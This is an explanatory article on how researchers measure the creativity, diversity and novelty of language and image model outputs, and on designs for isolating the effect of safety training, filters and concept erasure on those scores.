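# Measuring the Creativity and Originality of Generative Model Outputs Under Safety Constraints

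## What is measured and what counts as a safety measure

Generative models produce text, images or other media after training on large collections of existing work. Their developers also take steps to prevent harmful outputs, such as sexual images of real people or instructions for making weapons. Training that stops a model from explaining how to make a poison might also make its ordinary stories more alike or its villains less frightening. Researchers who study creativity under safety constraints try to measure whether this happens and whether the safety steps or some other part of the training causes it.

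### Creativity as novelty joined with value

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. They call this "the standard definition" and commonly cite a 2012 article of that name by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who called the two requirements originality and effectiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual argument that newness is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters may be new but would not be called creative.

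Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, express the definition as a formula. They argue against adding scores for originality and usefulness, because an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would get a high total on originality alone. They instead multiply the scores, using C = Uᵅ × Oᵝ, where usefulness U and originality O each range from 0 to 1 and the two exponents add up to 1. If either score is zero, creativity is zero. With equal exponents, a story scoring 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for usefulness gets 0.3, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. The exponents have to be chosen, so any single creativity score depends on how someone weighted the two parts. Kim and Runco also offer an optional term for the maker's intention, which they would set to zero for purely machine-made work. Including that term would give every such story a score of zero, making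 it impossible to compare them. Studies of safety measures therefore judge the product and leave aside whether a machine can be creative in any fuller sense.

The philosopher Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds a third condition, surprise. She also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison before her, but her remark is still imaginative. The distinction matters for language models because their training data very likely includes *Macbeth*.

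Value is the harder part of creativity to define. Boden thinks nobody could say how many meanings the word has, since tastes change over time and differ between groups. Value also need not mean moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Berys Gaut's proposal that a creative thing must be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can be creative without being morally good. Some philosophers reject even this condition, but it suits fiction well, since a poisoner's monologue can be excellent as a monologue. Safety measures act on this sort of material, and a rater who marks the monologue down for being wicked is not measuring its creative quality.

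### Four quantities that can move apart

Studies in this field report at least four different things under the name of creativity:

- **Diversity** is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another.
- **Novelty** is how far an output lies from a stated body of earlier work, such as the model's training data.
- **Originality** is how new a work appears to a rater or on a creativity test.
- **Creative quality** is how good a work is for its purpose, as judged by people or by a stand-in for them.

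Diversity belongs to a set, and a single story has none. The other three belong to single works, and researchers average them.

Suppose a model writes ten stories for the prompt "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper". All ten are competent. Roughly half are about loneliness, and the rest are about a rescue at sea. The table lists four ways a change to the model could alter this set of stories.

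| What the model now writes | Diversity | Novelty | Originality | Creative quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strange plot that nobody has used before, told ten times | falls | rises | rises | about the same |
| Ten famous plots, each moved to a lighthouse | rises | falls | falls | about the same |
| Near-copies of ten good but forgotten magazine stories | rises | falls | rises | rises |
| The old stories, except that four drift into nonsense | rises | rises | unclear | falls |

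The first row assumes that each rater reads only one story. A rater who read all ten would stop finding the plot original by about the third.

These measures also diverge on real data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, scored 17 language models on eight tasks for quality, novelty and diversity, and the novelty scores often had weak or negative correlations with the other two. *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty, notes that models with a poor grasp of instructions can show more diversity at lower quality, as in the nonsense row. So when a finished product shows less diversity than an untuned model, some of the "lost" diversity may have been the untuned model's failure to do the task.

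The gap between novelty and originality is wide. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages closely and make 8,618 judgements of individual expressions. The researchers separately computed how rare each expression was in a language model's training data. A rise of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative, meaning fresh, sensible and fitting in its context. Yet writers judged the rarest quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time. Some plain phrases were also judged creative. One writer marked "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as creative because of where it stood in the story, although it is built from common word sequences.

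Diversity can also fall while raters' scores rise. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors, some unaided and some with a list of suggestions from a language model. They measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar ones lie close together. Among native English speakers, the average similarity of a metaphor to the centre of its pool rose from 0.42 without help to 0.46 with suggested ideas. Raters who did not know which metaphors were assisted gave the assisted ones nearly 5 points more out of 100 for novelty and surprise, and about 3 more for aptness and explanation. The experiment did not test safety measures, but it shows why a study that reports only average ratings could miss a loss of variety.

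### How a base model becomes a product

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in its training data. Given the lighthouse prompt, it might write a story or might equally continue with more writing prompts, since many web pages are lists of prompts. Everything done to the model after this stage is called post-training.

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes two common forms of the next step, preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward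 model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

Safety training mostly uses the same methods with different examples. Developers train the model to imitate refusals of harmful requests, or they label a refusal as the preferred answer in a pair. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes instructing the model to refuse, collecting its refusals, and using them as the preferred answers. Developers can also train the model to give a softened answer, which does the task but tones down or leaves out part of what the user asked for.

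This makes it hard to isolate the effect of safety training. The Index model has a single DPO stage, with over 100,000 pairs, that trains writing, instruction following and safety together. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a Portuguese model trained on 478,000 preference pairs that covered safety, mathematics and general helpfulness. If either model's stories grew more alike after that stage, a before-and-after comparison could not show which kind of data was responsible. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) comes closer to a usable design because it adds safety training to existing models as a separate step, but its training mix also includes general instruction data, which could change a model's prose by itself.

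Some safety measures come before or after all this training. Developers can filter harmful text out of the original data, but *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that simple filtering can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe inputs. Once the model is trained, developers can add a standing instruction that accompanies every request, a prompt filter that checks what the user typed, and an output filter that checks the result before the user sees it.

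A safety measure is any step that developers take with the intention of preventing harmful output. Because this definition depends on intent, some cases are unclear. Training a model to sound courteous, for example, may serve safety, customer service or both. Training for tidy formatting or helpful answers is not a safety measure, even if it happens alongside safety training.

### Where safety measures act in an image model

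Most of the image studies concern diffusion models. In these models, a text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings. The image network then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains, with the embeddings steering the result towards the prompt. It can do this because it was trained to predict the noise added to real pictures. Many systems run the process on a compressed version of the image and expand it into pixels at the end.

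Developers can apply safety measures at five points. They can remove violent or sexual pictures from the training data. They can change the text encoder so that a word like "nude" no longer steers the picture toward nudity, or change the image network so that it no longer draws the content, whatever the wording. Both changes are forms of concept erasure, which means altering an image model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content. They can also leave the model unchanged and filter the prompt or the finished picture.

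### Three ways a safety measure can change the scores

A safety measure can affect the scores by removing outputs. If a user requests ten darker stories, in which the lighthouse keeper murders the man sent to replace him, the model may refuse four times, or a filter may block four stories, leaving six. The average quality of those six may be higher or lower than it would have been for all ten, although no story has changed. The average also depends on whether refusals are included.

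A safety measure can also alter the outputs it targets. The user still gets all ten stories, but the murder happens offstage and the keeper confesses by the second page. A study that only counts refusals would report no effect, because no request was refused. Similarly, an image model asked for a classical nude may produce a figure in a dress.

Critics worry most about changes in the responses to unrelated, harmless prompts. In this case, the original lighthouse stories, which have no murder in them, come out flatter or more alike after the safety measure is applied. Nobody intended this and no policy calls for it, so it is purely a loss.

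Safety measures can affect stories in different ways. An output filter that only passes or blocks cannot make a story duller, and the only harm it can do to a harmless prompt is to block a harmless story by mistake. Safety training changes the model's internal numbers (the weights), which produce both the murder stories and the harmless ones, so a change aimed at one kind can affect the other. Data filtering and concept erasure carry the same risk. A standing instruction does not change the weights, but it accompanies every request, so it might affect any story. We can therefore infer almost nothing about safety training from evidence that a filter does little harm to creativity, or about filters from similar evidence on safety training.

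### When sameness is wanted

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) offers a framework in which variation in a model's outputs is good or bad only relative to the purpose of the task, and it distinguishes four purposes. Variation is a fault when the purpose is factual accuracy, because answers that stray from the truth are errors. It is desirable when the purpose is to be useful or interesting to a user, as in brainstorming and fiction. Sameness is harmful when the purpose is fair representation, since a model that always defaults to the same kind of person leaves out everyone else. Sameness is the goal when the purpose is safety, so the model should decline to give bomb instructions however the user phrases the request.

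One request can involve several purposes. In Dhingra's example, a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should all give the same medical facts and omit dangerous doses, but vary in the treatments they offer. Likewise, if the keeper in the murder stories uses poison, all ten stories can omit a working recipe and still differ in plot, voice and ending. Safety and variety conflict only if the stories also become alike in other ways.

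What counts as a meaningful difference between responses depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds and defines a meaningful difference for each. For a mathematics problem, it is another method that reaches the same answer. For creative writing, it is a change in elements such as plot, genre or setting, not just vocabulary. Annotators who were asked whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different agreed on 90% of judgements overall but only 74% for creative writing, so even human judgement is a somewhat unreliable standard there.

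In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that developers try to make models uniformly safe, but post-training also makes them uniform in many other ways. Dhingra similarly writes that the narrowing of creative output is "widely attributed to alignment and post-training procedures driven by safety objectives". The attribution may be right, but the evidence offered for it is weaker than this wording suggests. Dhingra's appendix summarises six studies of diversity after post-training, but they examine RLHF, instruction tuning or post-training as a whole, and none isolates safety training. Their results also differ in direction. In Dhingra's summary, Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning made vocabulary more varied but sentence structure and meaning less so, and Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct programs than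 base models when only valid programs were counted.

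## Comparing a model with and without a safety measure

The easiest way to look for an effect of safety work is to compare a base model with the product built from it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for Olmo 3, a family of open models with published training data and intermediate versions. They took sixteen stories per prompt from each model. By their measure, the base model produced about 6.9 effectively different stories per prompt, compared with about 2.6 for the two finished models. A model judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

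A drop that size may not be due to safety training alone, because the finished models differ from the base model in many other ways. A base model receives a bare prompt and continues it, while a finished model receives the prompt inside markers that show whose turn it is. Karouzos and colleagues cite a finding by Yun and colleagues that these markers make outputs more alike. Finished models also differ in style. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, GPT-6 Astra tends toward formatted answers and "may use recurring phrases across sessions".

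Training for helpfulness reduces the diversity of a model's outputs, partly by removing failed attempts. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss this explains. When they counted only correct outputs, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions. Stories have no answer key, so it is much harder to tell how much of their lost diversity comes from removing failed attempts.

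### Designs that isolate the safety measure

A filter is the easiest safety measure to isolate because it does not change the model's weights. The tester generates all the stories with the filter off, then runs the filter on them and compares the full set with the stories that pass. Both sets come from the same batch, so random sampling cannot cause a difference between them.

Outsiders usually cannot switch off a company's filter, but some products come close to allowing a comparison with and without one. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 runs safety classifiers, which check requests and answers and can decline them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved customers. The refusal categories it names include cyber and biological topics, so comparing the two models would probably reveal little about murder stories. The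 newer pair is a less certain comparison because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also includes instructions for handling refusals from Mythos 5.2.

For safety training, the best design is to train the same model twice, once with safety examples and once without. Both runs start from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and use the same settings. The tester must also decide whether to replace the missing safety examples. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 preference pairs concern safety. Deleting them makes the second run shorter, which may narrow the model's outputs less. Replacing them with 10,000 general pairs adds more general preference tuning, which may narrow the outputs more. A careful study would try both. It would also repeat each run with different random seeds, because two runs on identical data still produce slightly different models.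 The effect of safety training may also differ between alignment methods, four of which Janiak and colleagues have studied.

Outsiders can only make this comparison with models they can train. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not support fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's reference page for the model.

If retraining is too expensive, a tester can compare the checkpoints that an open developer publishes after each training stage. Jun and colleagues compared checkpoints to study villains and dark fiction. The Olmo 3 results show what can go wrong with this design. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over fifteen tasks. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

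| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, although both versions drew on the same pool of prompts at that stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Think having already lost most of its diversity during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. A safety stage at the end of training could likewise look harmless because earlier stages had already removed most of the diversity.

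Instruct's −38 in the SFT column combines a deeper fall with a partial recovery, because its SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Karouzos and colleagues did not separate safety data from the other data within a stage, so their results cannot show how much of either loss came from safety examples.

A tester can also vary the strength of a safety measure in steps, for example by making safety examples 0, 5, 10 and 20% of the training data. If diversity falls a little at every step, chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester should also count harmful outputs at each step, to show how much variety is lost for each gain in protection. This approach suits image models well, because some erasure methods have a strength setting. Varying the training data still has the replacement problem, because if the total is fixed, adding safety examples means removing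 the same number of other examples.

### A two-by-two example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester starts from one base model and trains three others from it, one on general preference pairs, one on safety pairs, and one on both. The tester then asks each model for ten stories per prompt and counts how many have distinct plots.

| | Without safety pairs | With safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
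| **Without general preference pairs** | 8.0 (base model) | 7.4 |
| **With general preference pairs** | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The count falls from 8.0 in the base model to 4.2 in the fully trained one. General preference tuning without any safety data already lowers it to 4.5, so adding the safety data accounts for 0.3 of the 3.8 drop, or about 8%. Someone who compared only the base and fully trained models might have attributed the whole drop to safety training.

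The top right cell shows that safety pairs alone lower the base model's score by 0.6, twice the drop they cause after general tuning. Both figures are correct. A developer would regain 0.3 by dropping the safety data from the existing recipe, while 0.6 is the loss from adding safety data to an otherwise untuned model. Researchers should state which of the two they report.

### Three groups of prompts

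The tester also has to decide which stories to ask for. Prompts fall into three groups:

- **Harmless:** a lighthouse keeper trains the man sent to replace him.
- **Permitted but dark:** a lighthouse keeper poisons the man sent to replace him and tells the story himself.
- **Disallowed:** the same murder story, with a working recipe for the poison.

The tester should sort the prompts by a written policy before looking at any outputs. Otherwise, the tester may see a refusal and decide that the prompt was disallowed all along. It helps to write the prompts as variants of one scenario, as above, with similar length and detail. A detailed prompt leaves any model less room for different plots, so comparing a vague harmless prompt with a specific dark one would be unfair.

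An average over all three groups can hide the effect. In the next table, also invented, a tester tries two safety measures on 100 prompts. Each entry is the change in the number of distinct stories out of ten.

| Group | Number of prompts | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Permitted but dark | 10 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Disallowed | 10 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Average over all prompts | 100 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

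Measures A and B have identical averages, but a crime novelist would much prefer B. Measure A substantially harms crime fiction and doesn't affect ordinary stories, while B makes ordinary stories slightly more alike and doesn't affect crime fiction. Nearly half of each average comes from the disallowed group, where near-identical refusals replace some of the stories, as the policy intends.

Testers should therefore report each group separately. For the disallowed group, the refusal rate is more useful than a diversity score. It also confirms that the safety measure works, which matters because a measure that stops nothing would probably not reduce creativity either.

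### Sample counts and length

The tester needs to score the same number of samples per prompt from both models, because ten stories usually contain more distinct plots than six. If one model refuses four requests out of ten, the tester can draw six stories at random from the other model's ten, score them, and average the scores over many such draws. The tester counts the four refusals separately.

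Length can distort the scores too. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse, not Short* that common diversity measures favour shorter texts, and they found the same bias in a reward model they used to score quality. When they reproduced an earlier method that selects training examples for diversity, the stories it selected were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected, even though the stories were only five sentences long. Their own method accepts a pair of stories only if their lengths differ by at most five words.

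Safety training could make stories longer, for instance by adding a warning at the end, or shorter, by stopping before the violence starts. A tester can ask for 300 words and then compare only stories of similar length, as Deshpande and colleagues did with their pairs. Cutting every story to its first 200 words is simpler but loses the endings, where safety training might make a murderer suddenly repent. If the safety measure shortens the stories, matching them by length removes part of its effect, so it helps to report both matched and unmatched results. Length does not always matter, though. Karouzos and colleagues found that it did not explain which of their models were more diverse.

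### Hidden instructions and rewritten prompts

Chat apps often add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user never sees, and this can change the diversity of outputs by itself. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample system prompt for web design that tells the model it tends to converge on common choices and asks for varied themes and fonts. If only one of the two models received an instruction like this, the comparison could not isolate the effect of the safety measure. Testers should use the programming interface (API) where they can, and send both models the same system prompt or none.

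Some image services also have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. "A lighthouse keeper" might become a paragraph about an old man with a white beard in a yellow raincoat, and ten pictures of him will look alike even if the image model is capable of much more variety. If the service writes a new paragraph each time, the pictures can differ even if the image model adds little variety of its own. If the service returns the rewritten prompt, the tester should save it and check it for changes first. With an open image model, the tester can skip the rewriting and give both versions the same prompt.

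### Temperature, and models that no longer accept it

A language model gives every candidate for the next word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much a higher score raises a candidate's chance of being chosen. The probability of each candidate is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its score and T is the temperature. With two candidates that score 2 and 0, the first has an 88% chance at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. If the models with and without the safety measure run at different temperatures, the resulting difference in diversity can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the measure.

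Karouzos and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model was 1.0. Using the same temperature makes a clean comparison but may not reflect how people use each model, so a tester could also run each one at its recommended temperature. Raising the temperature does not simply restore lost variety. Rios-Sialer cites earlier work in which it added more incoherence than novelty.

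Testers cannot choose the temperature on many current models. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, along with top_p and top_k, two settings that restrict the choice to more likely words. For the earlier Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud service, temperature must be 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from GPT-6 requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so testers cannot set the temperature on those two models.

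Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it without returning an error. Temperature has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5 through the reseller OpenRouter, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. It also has no effect on two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach that cites Google's guide. A tester who ran one of these models at 0.2 and at 1.0 might wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect diversity. The tester can check whether the setting works by sending one story prompt twenty times at the lowest temperature and twenty times at the highest. If it does, the low-temperature stories should be much more alike.

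Without a temperature setting, a tester can still make a fair comparison:

- Leave the sampling settings at their defaults for both models, and take more samples if the results are noisy.
- Set the reasoning effort explicitly. Anthropic's default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5. The effect on stories may be small: when Karouzos and colleagues suppressed Think's written reasoning, its story diversity rose by 0.046, on a scale where the base model scored 0.54 and Think about 0.20.
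- Turn off automatic fallback. Anthropic has an option that re-runs declined requests on a different model, and this would mix two models' stories in one sample.
- Alternate requests between the two models over the same days. OpenAI lists only one snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, under the model's general name, so there is no dated version to return to later.
- Study temperature itself on an open model, or on a service that accepts the setting. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* gives a default of 1.0 and recommends 1.5 for creative writing.

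Asking for ten different stories in a single request is not a substitute for making ten separate requests, because each story then depends on the ones before it and the test measures how well the model avoids repeating itself when asked to.

### Error bars by prompt

In the two-by-two example, safety data reduced the number of distinct stories out of ten by 0.3. The number of prompts mostly determines whether a tester can tell such a loss from zero. Ten stories written for one prompt share that prompt's quirks, so 1,000 stories from 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations.

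The simplest remedy is to calculate the difference between the two models for each prompt and treat those differences as the data. If the differences have a standard deviation of s across P prompts, the standard error of their average is s/√P. Suppose s is 1.5, another invented figure. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval is 0.3 ± 0.29, which barely excludes zero. With 25 prompts, the interval is 0.3 ± 0.59, and the tester learns very little. Narrowing the interval to ± 0.1 would take about 860 prompts.

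Each prompt group needs enough prompts. Ten dark prompts with the same spread would give an interval of roughly ± 1, which is narrow enough to detect measure A's loss of 1.6 but not a loss of 0.5. With a budget of 1,000 stories, 100 prompts with ten stories each will usually give a better answer than ten prompts with 100 each.

Resampling gives similar error bars and works for almost any score. The tester draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the stories that both models wrote for each prompt drawn. The tester then recalculates the average difference and repeats this several thousand times. The error bar is the range that contains the middle 95% of these differences. If the prompts are variants of shared scenarios, the tester should draw whole scenarios when comparing the groups.

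These error bars cover only the choice of prompts and random variation in sampling. If the tester trained one model with safety data and one without, a difference of 0.3 could still come from the random seeds used in training, however many prompts the tester used. Ruling that out requires more training runs with different seeds.

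## Scoring the diversity and novelty of texts

People don't always agree on when two stories differ, although the invented examples above counted distinct stories as if they did. A tester therefore has to choose a score. Some scores compare the stories' words and others compare their meanings, and two reasonable scores can move in opposite directions on the same stories.

The tester also has to choose whether to score many answers to one prompt (per-input diversity) or one answer to each of many prompts (across-input diversity). *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) measures across-input diversity. By that measure, a model would look varied if its lighthouse story differed from its hospital story, even if it told the same story every time it got the same prompt. Most of the studies below ask for several answers to the same prompt, which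 is closer to what a novelist wants when brainstorming.

### Repeated words and phrases

The cheapest diversity score is distinct-n, which Guo and colleagues call Unique-n. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

The sentence "The keeper lit the lamp and the lamp lit the sea" has eleven words, six of them distinct, so its distinct-1 is 6/11, or 0.55. It has ten two-word sequences, eight of them distinct, so its distinct-2 is 0.80. For a set of stories, the tester pools all the n-grams before counting.

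Distinct-n is one of the measures that favour shorter texts, because longer ones reuse more words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows a roughly straight-line decline with length on several conversation datasets. Its correction replaces the total number of words, C, with the number of different words that C random draws from a vocabulary of V words would produce. If N is the number of different words in the texts, then

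corrected distinct = N / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]).

The corrected score stayed steady on the same datasets. It can exceed 1, so it is no longer a simple proportion.

The correction removes much less of the length effect when the set of stories is small. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, ten stories of 300 words each give a denominator of about 2,855, only 5% below the plain formula's 3,000. Doubling the stories' length widens this gap only to 9%. Real stories repeat words like "the" far more than random draws would, so most of the length effect would remain. A safer method for small sets is to draw the same number of n-grams at random from each model's stories. Guo and colleagues do this with 40,000 n-grams at a time.

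Self-BLEU measures how many phrases the stories share with one another. BLEU itself comes from machine translation, where it compares a translation with reference translations. If pₙ is the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in the references, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B lowers the score of a text that is shorter than its references. To get self-BLEU, the tester scores each story with all the others as its references and averages the results. A high self-BLEU means low diversity. Every extra story gives the others another chance of a match, so the score tends to rise with the size of the set.

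Neither score accounts for meaning. "The keeper drowned at dawn" and "As the sun rose, the sea took the old man" describe the same death but share only the word "the", so both scores rate them as very different. Nonsense also scores well on both, because a model that printed random words would repeat very few phrases.

### Distance between meanings

Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase. The tester converts each story into an embedding and measures the angle between every two of them. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. The mean embedding distance of n stories is

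D = average of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)] over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

where eᵢ is the embedding of story i. Ten stories make 45 pairs.

This score measures something quite different from distinct-n. Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of score across models and tasks and found a correlation of −0.14, so reporting only one of them gives very little information about the other.

Embedding distance is also a fairly rough guide to what readers notice. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate 90 pairs of answers, first for overall similarity and later for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and at 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. A method that used the same embedding model but matched the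 answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61 for meaning. In one pair, the embedding similarity was 0.85, but the annotators gave the two answers 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers train embedding models mainly for search, where a shared topic counts as a match. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always have the same topic.

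Another approach uses an entailment model, which reads two passages and estimates the probability that the second must be true if the first is. A simple entailment-based distance between texts x and y is

d(x, y) = 1 − ½ [P(x entails y) + P(y entails x)],

averaged over all pairs. Two paraphrases entail each other, so their distance is close to 0 whatever words they use. The weakness is that small details break entailment. "Anna, a lighthouse keeper, drowns" does not entail "Bella, a lighthouse keeper, drowns", although a reader would call it the same plot. Whole stories contain hundreds of such details, so nearly every pair may score close to 1. The method suits single sentences better, including one-sentence plot summaries.

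### Counting functionally distinct answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time.

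Their program takes a model's answers one at a time and uses a classifier to compare each with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches or starts a new one. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers, and is unrelated to the similarly named distinct-n. The count can depend on the order of the answers. For example, if the classifier matches story A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the three stories may end up in one group or two.

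A second score, utility_k, also includes quality:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new(i) × uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is a reward model's estimate of the i-th answer's quality, from 1 to 10, and new(i) is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an earlier one. The number p is the probability that the user asks for another after each answer, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8. Suppose three stories have qualities 8, 8 and 6. If all three are distinct, utility is about 7.5. If the second repeats the first, utility falls to 4.9.

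Zhang and colleagues took ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models that are now old, and scored each model on its number of distinct answers and its utility. A different model came first on each score. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, averaged 6.7 distinct answers out of ten, the most, but its utility was only 2.8. Gemma-2-2b had the highest utility, at 4.6, and averaged 5.7 distinct answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more diverse than most models' answers. They all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers.

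Some researchers use a utility score that penalises weak answers, while others measure diversity only among answers that pass a quality check. Another measure, the branching factor, uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many next words are plausible.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow an idea from ecology, where researchers measure a forest's diversity by its effective number of species. A forest with two equally common species has an effective number of 2, but if one is rare, the number is closer to 1. The Vendi score extends this to items that are partly alike, so a tester does not have to decide whether two stories are the same or different.

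The tester first builds a table K of the similarity between every two stories, with 1 for each story compared with itself, and divides every entry by the number of stories, n. The eigenvalues of that table, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each one gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

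counting 0 × ln 0 as 0. It is 1 if all the stories are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

Suppose a model writes four stories. The first two are identical, the last two are identical, and the two distinct stories have similarity s. The first two rows of K are then (1, 1, s, s) and the last two are (s, s, 1, 1). The matrix K/4 has two nonzero eigenvalues, (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The first reflects what all four stories share, and the second the difference between the pairs. The other two eigenvalues are zero because two of the four stories are duplicates.

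| Similarity between the two plots | Nonzero eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.38 |

The model wrote two plots in every row, but the score is 2 only when the embeddings treat the plots as completely unrelated.

The Vendi score can distinguish between sets with the same mean embedding distance. The set in the first row of the table consists of two plots, each appearing twice. Four of its six pairs have distance 1 and two have distance 0, so the mean is 0.67. Four different stories with pairwise similarity 1/3 have the same mean, but their Vendi score is 3.46, compared with 2.00 for the duplicated plots. Friedman and Dieng also show that mean distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. In a large set, going from two equally common unrelated plots to four and then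 eight raises the mean distance from 0.50 to 0.75 and then 0.88, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

The Vendi score doesn't measure quality, and it depends entirely on the similarity measure used. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives its range as 1 to n, where n is the number of texts, but stories written for the same prompt never score near n. If ten stories all have different plots and every pair has an embedding similarity of 0.7, the score is about 3.2, so it can't be read as the number of different stories.

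### Why similarity figures need a human baseline

The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers uses raw embedding similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and reported results for 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

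But most of those random pairs answer different requests, and any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original study's data to measure the similarity of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one answer might describe time as a river and another as a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified ideas by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they had Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea from the text alone.

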